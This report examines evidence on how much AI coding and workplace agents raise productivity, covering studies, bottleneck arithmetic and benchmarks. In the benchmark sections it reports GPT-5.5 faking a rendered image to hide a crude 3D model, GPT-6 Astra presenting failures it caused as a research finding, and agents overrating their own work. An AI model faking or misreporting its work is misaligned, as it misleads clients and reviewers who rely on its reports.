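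METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but it cannot say by how much. Measuring the speedup will get harder as agents become more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

*How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, an article in the engineering research newsletter RDEL, describes a small experiment in which 20 developers attempted realistic tasks with GitHub Copilot, an assistant they already used, and with OpenHands, an agent that was new to them. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with the assistant. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so an independent test with more people would be useful.

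Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor's agent in ordinary use by counting the pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, that organisations merged (accepted). His main comparison covers 24 organisations that already used Cursor and eight that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default setting, the 24 merged 39% more pull requests relative to the trend in the other eight, according to *The productivity impact of coding agents* by Cursor's president (Schulz, 2025). The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly either, so developers probably did not raise the count just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

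The agent in this study gave advice and also wrote and edited code across a project, but developers requested the work and could reject its edits. The result is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment because the organisations chose whether to use Cursor, and those that chose it early may have been speeding up for other reasons. Eight organisations also provide limited evidence for estimating what would have happened without the agent.

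Quality may also suffer in ways that reversals do not reveal. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines open-source projects that adopted Cursor. *Agentic Much?* summarises research of this kind as showing that projects speed up in the first two months, while their code becomes more complex and triggers more warnings from automated checks over time. Complex code can run well and still slow down the next person who has to change it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds far smaller gains in later stages of production than in writing code, so much of the extra code may never reach users.

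### Why measures of productivity disagree

The developers in METR's first experiment misjudged their own speed, but even people who judge theirs perfectly can give very different figures, depending on what they count. Suppose an analyst spends her 40-hour week writing ten reports, at four hours each. With AI, a report takes three hours. Her firm needs only ten, so she spends the ten hours saved on building five interactive dashboards, at two hours each. Without AI, each dashboard would have taken 14 hours, and she would not have built any. Her colleagues find a dashboard about a fifth as useful as a report.

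| What she could count | Without AI | With AI | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 4 | 3 | 1.33 times as fast |
| Hours the week's work would take by hand | 40 | 110 | 2.75 times as fast |
| Items finished | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times as many |
| Value, in reports | 10 | 11 | 1.1 times as much |
| Value if two of the AI-assisted reports turn out to be useless | 10 | 9 | 0.9 times as much |

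She could truthfully say that AI makes her almost three times as fast, even though her employer gets less from her than before.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that part of the difference comes from tasks that matter little but that AI makes quick enough to do, such as building dashboards.

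Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

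Apart from these differences in definition, people sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well AI works. The recruiters in the interview experiment expected the agent to conduct worse interviews and to lead to fewer offers and lower retention, and all three predictions were wrong. A firm's staff can therefore be a poor guide to whether its agents work.

Counting output doesn't rely on memory, but it can mismeasure productivity. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can make code longer without making it do more, and that developers can divide the same work into more pieces. They therefore fixed the list of tasks before random assignment and measured how long each one took. The developers' work also had to pass the projects' usual review, so they could not save time by submitting poor code.

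To adjust for quality, someone has to decide what counts as good work and wait long enough to tell whether the work was good. At Alibaba, customers' ratings improved, but the share of problems that came back did not. Merali relied on graders, who could assess a report but not whether a client would have benefited from it. An accounts department would learn more by counting correct payments than by counting invoices processed, but it would discover some of the wrong payments only weeks later, when a supplier complained.

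### Who gains most

Weaker and less experienced workers usually gain most from AI advice. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found this among technical-support staff, and Ni and colleagues found it at Alibaba. MIT Sloan reports that in the three coding experiments, junior developers increased their output by 27% to 39% and senior developers by 8% to 13%. This is probably because the assistant supplies knowledge that experienced workers already have. Advice can even hinder people who work well without it, as it seems to have done with the top workers at Alibaba. Those workers were all fairly new to the job, so that result is about skill rather than long experience.

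Agents may shift the advantage towards experienced people. Sarkar found that less experienced developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's autocomplete, which proposes the next few words or lines, while more experienced developers were more likely to accept code from its agent. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that an additional 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. Experienced developers were also more likely to have the agent plan a change before it wrote any code.

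Sarkar suggests that agents may shift a developer's work from typing code to giving instructions and judging the results (quoted in LeadDev, *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent*, 2025). Experience helps with both, because somebody who knows a project well can explain what a change must not break and quickly tell whether the agent has broken it.

Experienced developers' higher rate of accepting agent-written code does not prove that they gain more from using an agent. Schulz suggests that they accept more because they give the agent better-defined tasks, which are easier to complete. They might also accept more because they can repair the code quickly themselves. Testing whether they gain more would require giving the same tasks to experienced and inexperienced developers, with and without an agent, and measuring how much correct work each group finished.

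## Why faster tasks do not become equal gains for the firm

A firm gains from a faster task only if it produces more, produces something better or pays for fewer hours. That depends on the rest of the workflow, much of which people still do at their old speed.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a disputed invoice takes 50 minutes of work. Reading the documents, comparing them and writing to the supplier take 30 minutes. A phone call to the supplier and a manager's approval take the other 20. If an agent does the reading, comparing and writing five times faster, those tasks take 6 minutes and the whole job takes 26, which is 1.92 times as fast as before. Even if the agent needed no time, the job would still take 20 minutes, which is 2.5 times as fast as before.

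The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the agent speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster it does that part. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share.

Making the agent faster brings smaller and smaller gains. An agent fifty times as fast as the clerk, rather than five times, would cut the job from 26 minutes to 20.6. Halving the time for the phone call and the approval would cut it from 26 to 16. Similarly, at Alibaba, quicker diagnoses barely shortened customers' chats.

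The formula also assumes that the other steps take as long as they did before. An agent can make them longer, because somebody has to check its work. If the clerk spends 12 minutes checking, the invoice takes 38 minutes and the speed-up falls to 1.32, and with 24 minutes of checking there is no speed-up at all.

Even a real time saving may not lower the firm's costs. In the earlier example of an accounts department, an agent saved 435 hours a month. If the firm keeps the same clerks on the same salaries and receives no more invoices, it spends as much as before, plus the price of the agent. It could benefit from the saved hours by leaving vacancies unfilled or having the clerks work on early-payment discounts, but the hours could also go into low-value tasks, like the analyst's dashboards.

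### The queue for review

Amdahl's law describes a single job, but a firm handles a stream of jobs, and they pile up wherever one stage is slower than the stage before it.

Suppose one manager approves payments and can clear an average of ten a day. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to decide than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to the manager's decision is:

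time = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the manager can clear in a day and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests per day | Share of the manager's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows without limit |

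Going from 8 requests a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average request take four times as long. This happens because the manager can't save idle time for later. If no requests arrive on Monday morning and six arrive together that afternoon, the free morning doesn't help clear them. A manager with slack clears such a backlog quickly, but one who is busy 95% of the time takes days. If every approval took exactly the same time, the average at 9.5 requests a day would be about one day instead of two, but it would still climb steeply as arrivals approached the manager's limit of ten a day. At 12 requests a day, the backlog grows by about two a day, so about 40 payments are waiting after 20 working days.

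When an agent prepares payments faster, more of them reach the manager for approval, but the manager can't review any more than before. The firm can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down, shorten each review or let some payments through without review. Shorter reviews require no extra staff, but people who approve many requests tend to check each one less carefully.

### A company that doubled its code

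Software development offers the best test of this so far, because developers keep detailed records of who wrote and reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

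The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI therefore fairly clearly increased pull requests, but by an uncertain amount.

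The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

Reviewers could not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which more than tripled, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Pull requests that a person commented on took longer to merge, as the queue model predicts. Before the surge, nine in ten of these merged within about 63 hours of the first commit (a saved set of changes). At the worst point, that rose to 114 hours.

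The company responded mostly by sending fewer pull requests to human reviewers. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Average waits then improved, but only because more pull requests skipped the slow queue for human review. Those that still went through it took up to 73 hours in 2026, longer than before the surge.

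It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. But with twice as many pull requests, the number left unmerged per developer more than tripled, from about two a month to nearly seven, though some may have merged later. These are weak measures of quality. A change can merge easily because it is good or because nobody looked at it, and none of the measures would detect a security flaw that attackers find a year later.

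Other studies report mixed findings on how people review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without explicitly reviewing them. All three findings could be true if some teams handle the extra code by working harder on reviews and others by skipping them.

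The company also paid more for each change. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That is small next to an engineer's salary, but more than ten times the cost nine months earlier, and it excludes the reviewers' time. The study does not measure revenue or what customers got from the extra code. The researchers regard their company as close to a best case and treat the results as an upper bound for the industry.

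### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, examines later stages of software production. The researchers tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They compared the two groups' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

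| Change in output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The gains from the first two kinds of tool shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing a packaged version of the software for people to use.

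The study's best-known comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The commits figure combines all three kinds of tool, but the releases figure covers only autocomplete and the agents that work alongside a developer, because the autonomous agents could not release software themselves. Without the autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

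The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what comes from the previous stage with human effort. How much a stage produces depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. The researchers' best fit is 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work and 0.25 on human effort. With those values, a standard formula of this type is:

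output = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the incoming work and *h* is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. If *x* doubles and *h* stays at 1, output rises by about 43%. If *x* grows without limit, output never rises by more than 59%. The next stage receives this smaller increase and shrinks it again. As in Amdahl's law, the part that people do sets a ceiling, but this model has a ceiling at every stage.

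The researchers fitted the two numbers to the autocomplete results alone, and they describe the model as highly stylised. Agents did better at the middle stages than the model predicts, probably because they can write whole pull requests as well as lines of code. If agents also learn to test and review reliably, the gap between code and releases could narrow.

More releases also do not necessarily lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those from earlier months had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new apps on Google's Android store and new extensions for its Chrome browser did not rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have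 only so much time to find and try new ones, but the researchers can't tell which.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, so the commit figures may be too high. People who took up Docker, a popular programming tool that does not use AI, also made 23% more commits afterwards, perhaps because developers try new tools when they are busy. Releases may lag behind code by more than 30 weeks. GitHub's public projects and the app stores also leave out software that firms write for internal use, including accounting software. The study used data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, but the finding that most of the extra code never becomes a release is unlikely to help sell it.

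### What executives report

Few firms outside software measure their work this carefully, so researchers have to survey them. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

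The executives expected larger changes over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7% on average. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which is close to Anthropic's most cautious estimates. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the executives were forecasting and Anthropic worked from records of how people use Claude. Both figures are far below what the savings on individual tasks would suggest.

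Executives can easily be wrong about this. The survey usually defines productivity as sales per employee, which also changes with prices and demand. If AI raised it by half a percent while sales swung by 10%, few finance directors would notice, and "no impact" would be an honest answer. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many were reporting on something they seldom saw. Their forecasts may also be based more on what they read than on what they have measured. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5%, so at least one group's forecast is wrong.

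Still, the survey has advantages over those published by consultancies and software companies. Central banks helped recruit the executives, who took part unpaid, and the research funders do not sell AI. The AI users Microsoft surveyed were far more positive, but both results can be true. A worker who saves an hour a week notices it, but the firm's sales per employee do not change unless that hour produces something customers pay for.

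The survey covered AI in general. The most common use was generating text, and few firms had deployed agents by the end of 2025, so the 89% mainly reflects chatbots and older tools. It is weak evidence about firms that let an agent run a whole workflow.

### Agents and job advertisements

If agents were already replacing work, firms might hire fewer people before their sales figures changed. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in online job postings. Few firms disclose how much they use agents, so the researchers used share prices to infer which firms agents affect most.

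One study began with data from OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Tokens counted as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool, such as a database query. Agents accounted for 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 8.5% in September 2025, 53.9% in April 2026 and 76.8% in September 2026. Their share of requests was probably much smaller, because in a 2026 sample an agent's request used about 48,000 tokens, compared with about 9,500 for requests that were neither agent tasks nor coding. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from companies in general.

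For each listed firm, the researchers then estimated:

share return = α + β × (growth in agentic tokens) + γ × (market return) + error

The researchers estimated β for each firm from weekly data over 26 weeks and updated it every month. A firm's β is high if its shares tended to beat the market in weeks when the use of agents grew unusually fast. This is a rather indirect measure of exposure to agents, since investors might buy the shares because they expect the firm to save on wages or because they expect it to sell more. In either case, 26 weeks of data give a noisy estimate. As a check, the researchers looked at firms' later regulatory filings. A firm with a β one standard deviation above average, roughly in the top sixth, was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. β therefore does capture some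 real exposure to agents, but only weakly.

The researchers matched these estimates to 34.8 million American job postings from 1,784 listed companies. Firms with a β one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. The researchers also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, after which the use of agents rose sharply. In the months before the release, postings did not differ significantly between firms with higher and lower exposure. In the six months after it, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in postings. A similar estimate that also controls for exposure to AI in general amounts to about 82 fewer postings for a firm with the average number, 2,006.

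The fall came almost entirely from less senior jobs. In the estimate that adjusts for general exposure to AI, postings for non-senior positions grew by 4.54% less after the release, while the effect on senior positions was close to zero. Postings that required less than six years of experience fell by a similar amount relative to other firms, and those that required more did not fall significantly. This fits the evidence from programming that agents may give an advantage to people with the experience to direct and check them. Firms might also find it easier to stop advertising for trainees than to lose a senior engineer.

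Borri and colleagues found the largest effect in health care and only a small, statistically insignificant one in technology and telecommunications. This is surprising if agents caused the change, because Claude Code is a programming tool and one would expect its release to matter most to technology companies. Agents might be spreading through hospital administration, or investors might be using health companies' shares to bet on something else that happened to move with agent use. The method can't rule out the second explanation, although the researchers compare firms within the same industry and control for size, profitability and recent share returns.

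Job postings measure neither employment nor productivity. A firm that advertises less may have the same number of staff because fewer people are leaving, or because it hires through an agency or fills several jobs from one advertisement. Postings may fall because productivity has risen and the firm needs fewer people to produce as much, or because managers *expect* agents to do the work, even if productivity has not changed. The estimates also compare more exposed firms with less exposed ones, so they would have shown no effect if agents had led every firm to cut its postings by a tenth.

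### The optimists' reply

Optimists accept most of these findings but argue that firms have to reorganise before they gain. One optimist and his colleagues compare their company's slow progress to the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, when spending on information technology raised productivity only when firms also reorganised workflows and developed new skills. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs above its starting point.

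The dip comes partly from accounting. Suppose a department of 50 people processes 5,000 claims a month, or 100 each. For a year, five of them stop processing claims and redesign the process around agents. The other 45 handle 4,500 claims a month, so output per employee falls to 90. The firm's accounts record the five salaries as a cost but don't record the new process as an asset. The next year, all 50 process claims and handle 120 each a month. Because the productivity figures leave out the redesign work that made this gain possible, they make the first year look worse than it was and the second look better.

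On this view, firms surveyed in late 2025 were at the low point of the J-curve. The software company partly fits this pattern. Its developers' productivity rose about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months, while the company rebuilt its review process around automated checks.

But the slow rise could have a simpler explanation: the models got better. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations and could not. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after real releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gives some support to the simpler explanation. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell, levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Autocomplete in 2022, which ran on a model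 that hardly changed, showed no such growth. If better models explain most of the improvement, a firm could get much of it by waiting for the next release, without redesigning anything.

The J-curve is also hard to refute, because its supporters can describe any year of flat productivity as the bottom of the J. Testing it would require following the same firms for several years and recording how much they spend on redesigning workflows and retraining staff, and how much they use agents. Output should be measured as finished work, such as correctly paid claims per hour, including the hours of reviewers and the redesign team. Ideally, a large company would redesign the process in randomly chosen branches and add the same agents to the unchanged process in the others. If the J-curve explains the gains, the redesigned branches should fall behind at first and later overtake the rest. If the gains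 come from better models instead, both groups should improve together whenever a new model is introduced.

Yotzov and colleagues could run an easier, partial test in Britain, where they can already match executives' answers to their companies' published accounts. By early 2029, they could check whether the firms that expected the largest gains from AI got them.

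## How often agents finish whole jobs unaided

A firm would need far fewer reviewers if agents could finish whole jobs correctly on their own. Agents now get most steps right, but a job can have dozens of steps, and a single mistake may ruin it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance of finishing the job without an error is:

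P = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails at almost one in five 20-step jobs. To finish 95% of such jobs, it could make only about one error in every 390 steps.

Signal65, a technology analyst firm, found that the best model it had tested, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 98.6% of single jobs. For IT professionals, the hardest role it tested, it puts the model's success on five-step workflows at about 90%. Multiplying the 98.6% rate over five steps gives 93%, but Signal65 also counts the steps in which the model looks up information, which lowers its figure.

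Errors often cluster, though, and then the formula underestimates how many jobs the agent finishes. Suppose 80% of a firm's invoices are routine, and the agent gets 99.5% of the steps right on those. The other 20% are badly scanned or oddly laid out, and it gets only 77% of the steps right. It still gets 95% of steps right on average, but it finishes 72% of 20-step jobs, twice as many as the formula predicts, because most of its errors fall on the same few invoices. However, errors with a shared cause can affect many jobs at once. If a firm forgets to update its procedure for large invoices, every copy of the agent will make the same mistake until somebody notices.

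Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent gets a share *p* of steps right at first and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate at each step is p + r(1 − p). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors therefore has an effective rate of 99%, and it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs, compared with 36% without repairs.

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. It can react to an error message when an accounting program rejects an entry, but it gets only a confirmation when a bank pays the wrong account. A second agent can help by checking the first one's work, as long as it notices different errors. If each agent independently catches 80% of errors, 4% get past both, but as many as 20% do if the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

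The formula also assumes that the agent can usually do every step. A job with one step that the agent can't do at all will fail every time, even if it has only three steps.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete work that clients have paid for. It uses 240 projects, mostly from the freelancing website Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and charged an average of $633.

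The agent gets the brief and the files, works alone, and submits its result. Three people then compare the result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between them. High agreement was likely anyway, because nearly all the early work was unacceptable, and two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

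| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's rate was 16.1% when first published in July 2026, and both Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported this figure. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, now gives 15.8% without explaining the change. The original figure is consistent with 37 successes in the 230 projects that the researchers keep private, so the two figures may differ only in whether they include the ten public projects. The leaderboard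 has no score for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

With only 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's rate by about five percentage points either way, but the rate is still clearly higher than the 2.5% at launch.

Part of the increase comes from giving the agents more time, better tools and feedback. Brand and Burnham note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the agents at first had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The models have also improved. Under much the same conditions, Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8.

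Fable 5 had a larger budget, up to $150 a project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the freelancers charged on average. Most attempts should cost less than $150, which would lower that figure, but the estimate doesn't include the time someone would spend finding the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

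Scale Labs judged 45.6% of the failures to be of poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 35.7% to be incomplete, such as a video that stopped partway through. Others had corrupt files or were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. Early successes were mostly in audio editing, simple images such as logos, report writing and data retrieval. Fable 5's work looks far better, but it still has flaws that a client would notice. For one project, it redesigned an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. The ring was attractive, but the prongs that held the stone were too crude for professional work.

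### Why an AI judge overrated the newer models

Having people judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its pass mark using four older models, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. It was then too lenient with two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Those rates are 2.9 and 2.3 times as high as the human judges' rates.

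Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program, turning it around and inspecting its shape. The Center for AI Safety points out that agents are still weak at operating such software, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to fake the picture. A judge that looked only at the picture might miss flaws that anyone who opened the model would see.

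This probably also explains why the judge did worse on the newer models. Older models' work was often bad in obvious ways, so even a lenient judge could reject it. As models get better at making bad work look finished, a judge applying the same standard accepts more of it.

The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could help a firm choose between two agents, but it would be a poor way to decide whether either is ready to work alone.

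### Longer jobs and time horizons

METR estimates each model's time horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%, and measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

These horizons follow from the compounding formula if the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then:

P = (1/2)^(t/h)

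where *h* is the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours, and the agent could manage 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes.

The measured gap is wider than the formula predicts. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, while the formula would put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. We would expect this if some short tasks are hard for AI and some long ones are easy. In May 2026, METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, because it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

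Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results may not apply to other work. The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. If a 16-hour horizon applied to freelance work, a model with that horizon should complete about half of the projects, but no tested model has come close.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took professionals longer. Agents often failed at tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took only minutes to produce digital art or code that would have taken a person hours.

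Longer projects may still be harder within each kind of work. Suppose agents succeed at 20% of short design projects and 15% of long ones, and at 2% of short music projects and 1% of long ones. If half the short projects and three-quarters of the long ones are in design, the overall success rate is 11% for short projects and 11.5% for long ones, even though agents do worse on long projects of both kinds.

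In freelance work, agents seem to fail mainly because they can't do certain steps well, rather than because small errors build up over a long job. The length of an accounts payable process is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can handle it. A firm would do better to look for the hardest step, such as deciding whether a supplier's explanation is believable.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

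Freelance projects come with a complete brief, but employees have to get much of the information they need from colleagues and old files. Epoch tested agents on this kind of work by giving them tasks from its own staff.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch then graded the work against the standards it sets for its staff.

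Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items (the things that good work must do) on average. The researchers would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

Models that score 65% may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones, so the score does not mean that they are two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. Hong and colleagues give the example of a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused them. Someone who checked only that the experiment had run and that the report had a conclusion might have accepted the report.

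The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of its house style, but the result contained so much that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart.

Epoch also removed the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining test will get harder and its scores will understate progress. An accounts department might similarly find that an agent can take over checking for duplicates long before it can settle disputes with suppliers.

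Hong and colleagues suggest that results like these help explain why AI has had so little effect on the economy, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

A few weeks later Epoch tested six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### Why other tests give higher scores

In February 2026, the best score was about 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. In both tests, experts compare an AI's work with a professional's.

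GDPval tests AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, the AI must prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that it must find online. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of cases and rated the two as equal in another 14%. Most of the tasks involve research and writing, and language models handle text much better than video or 3D design. Professionals wrote the tasks for the test and included the information needed, so the AI seldom has to work out what the client wants.

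APEX-Agents, a test from the recruiting company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each takes a person about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. Brand and Burnham say this is probably because the agent has to find what it needs among irrelevant files and half-finished projects, and because the test's creators revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. The two also suspect that the software around the models limits their performance, because it offers 79 tools that the agent has to learn and manage. An AI judge grades the answers, but it checks specific facts, which is easier than judging something like a bathroom design.

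In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text tasks from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study included only tasks that a language model could in principle do. It counted work as successful if its quality was minimally sufficient, so Epoch's managers would probably reject some of the work that passed.

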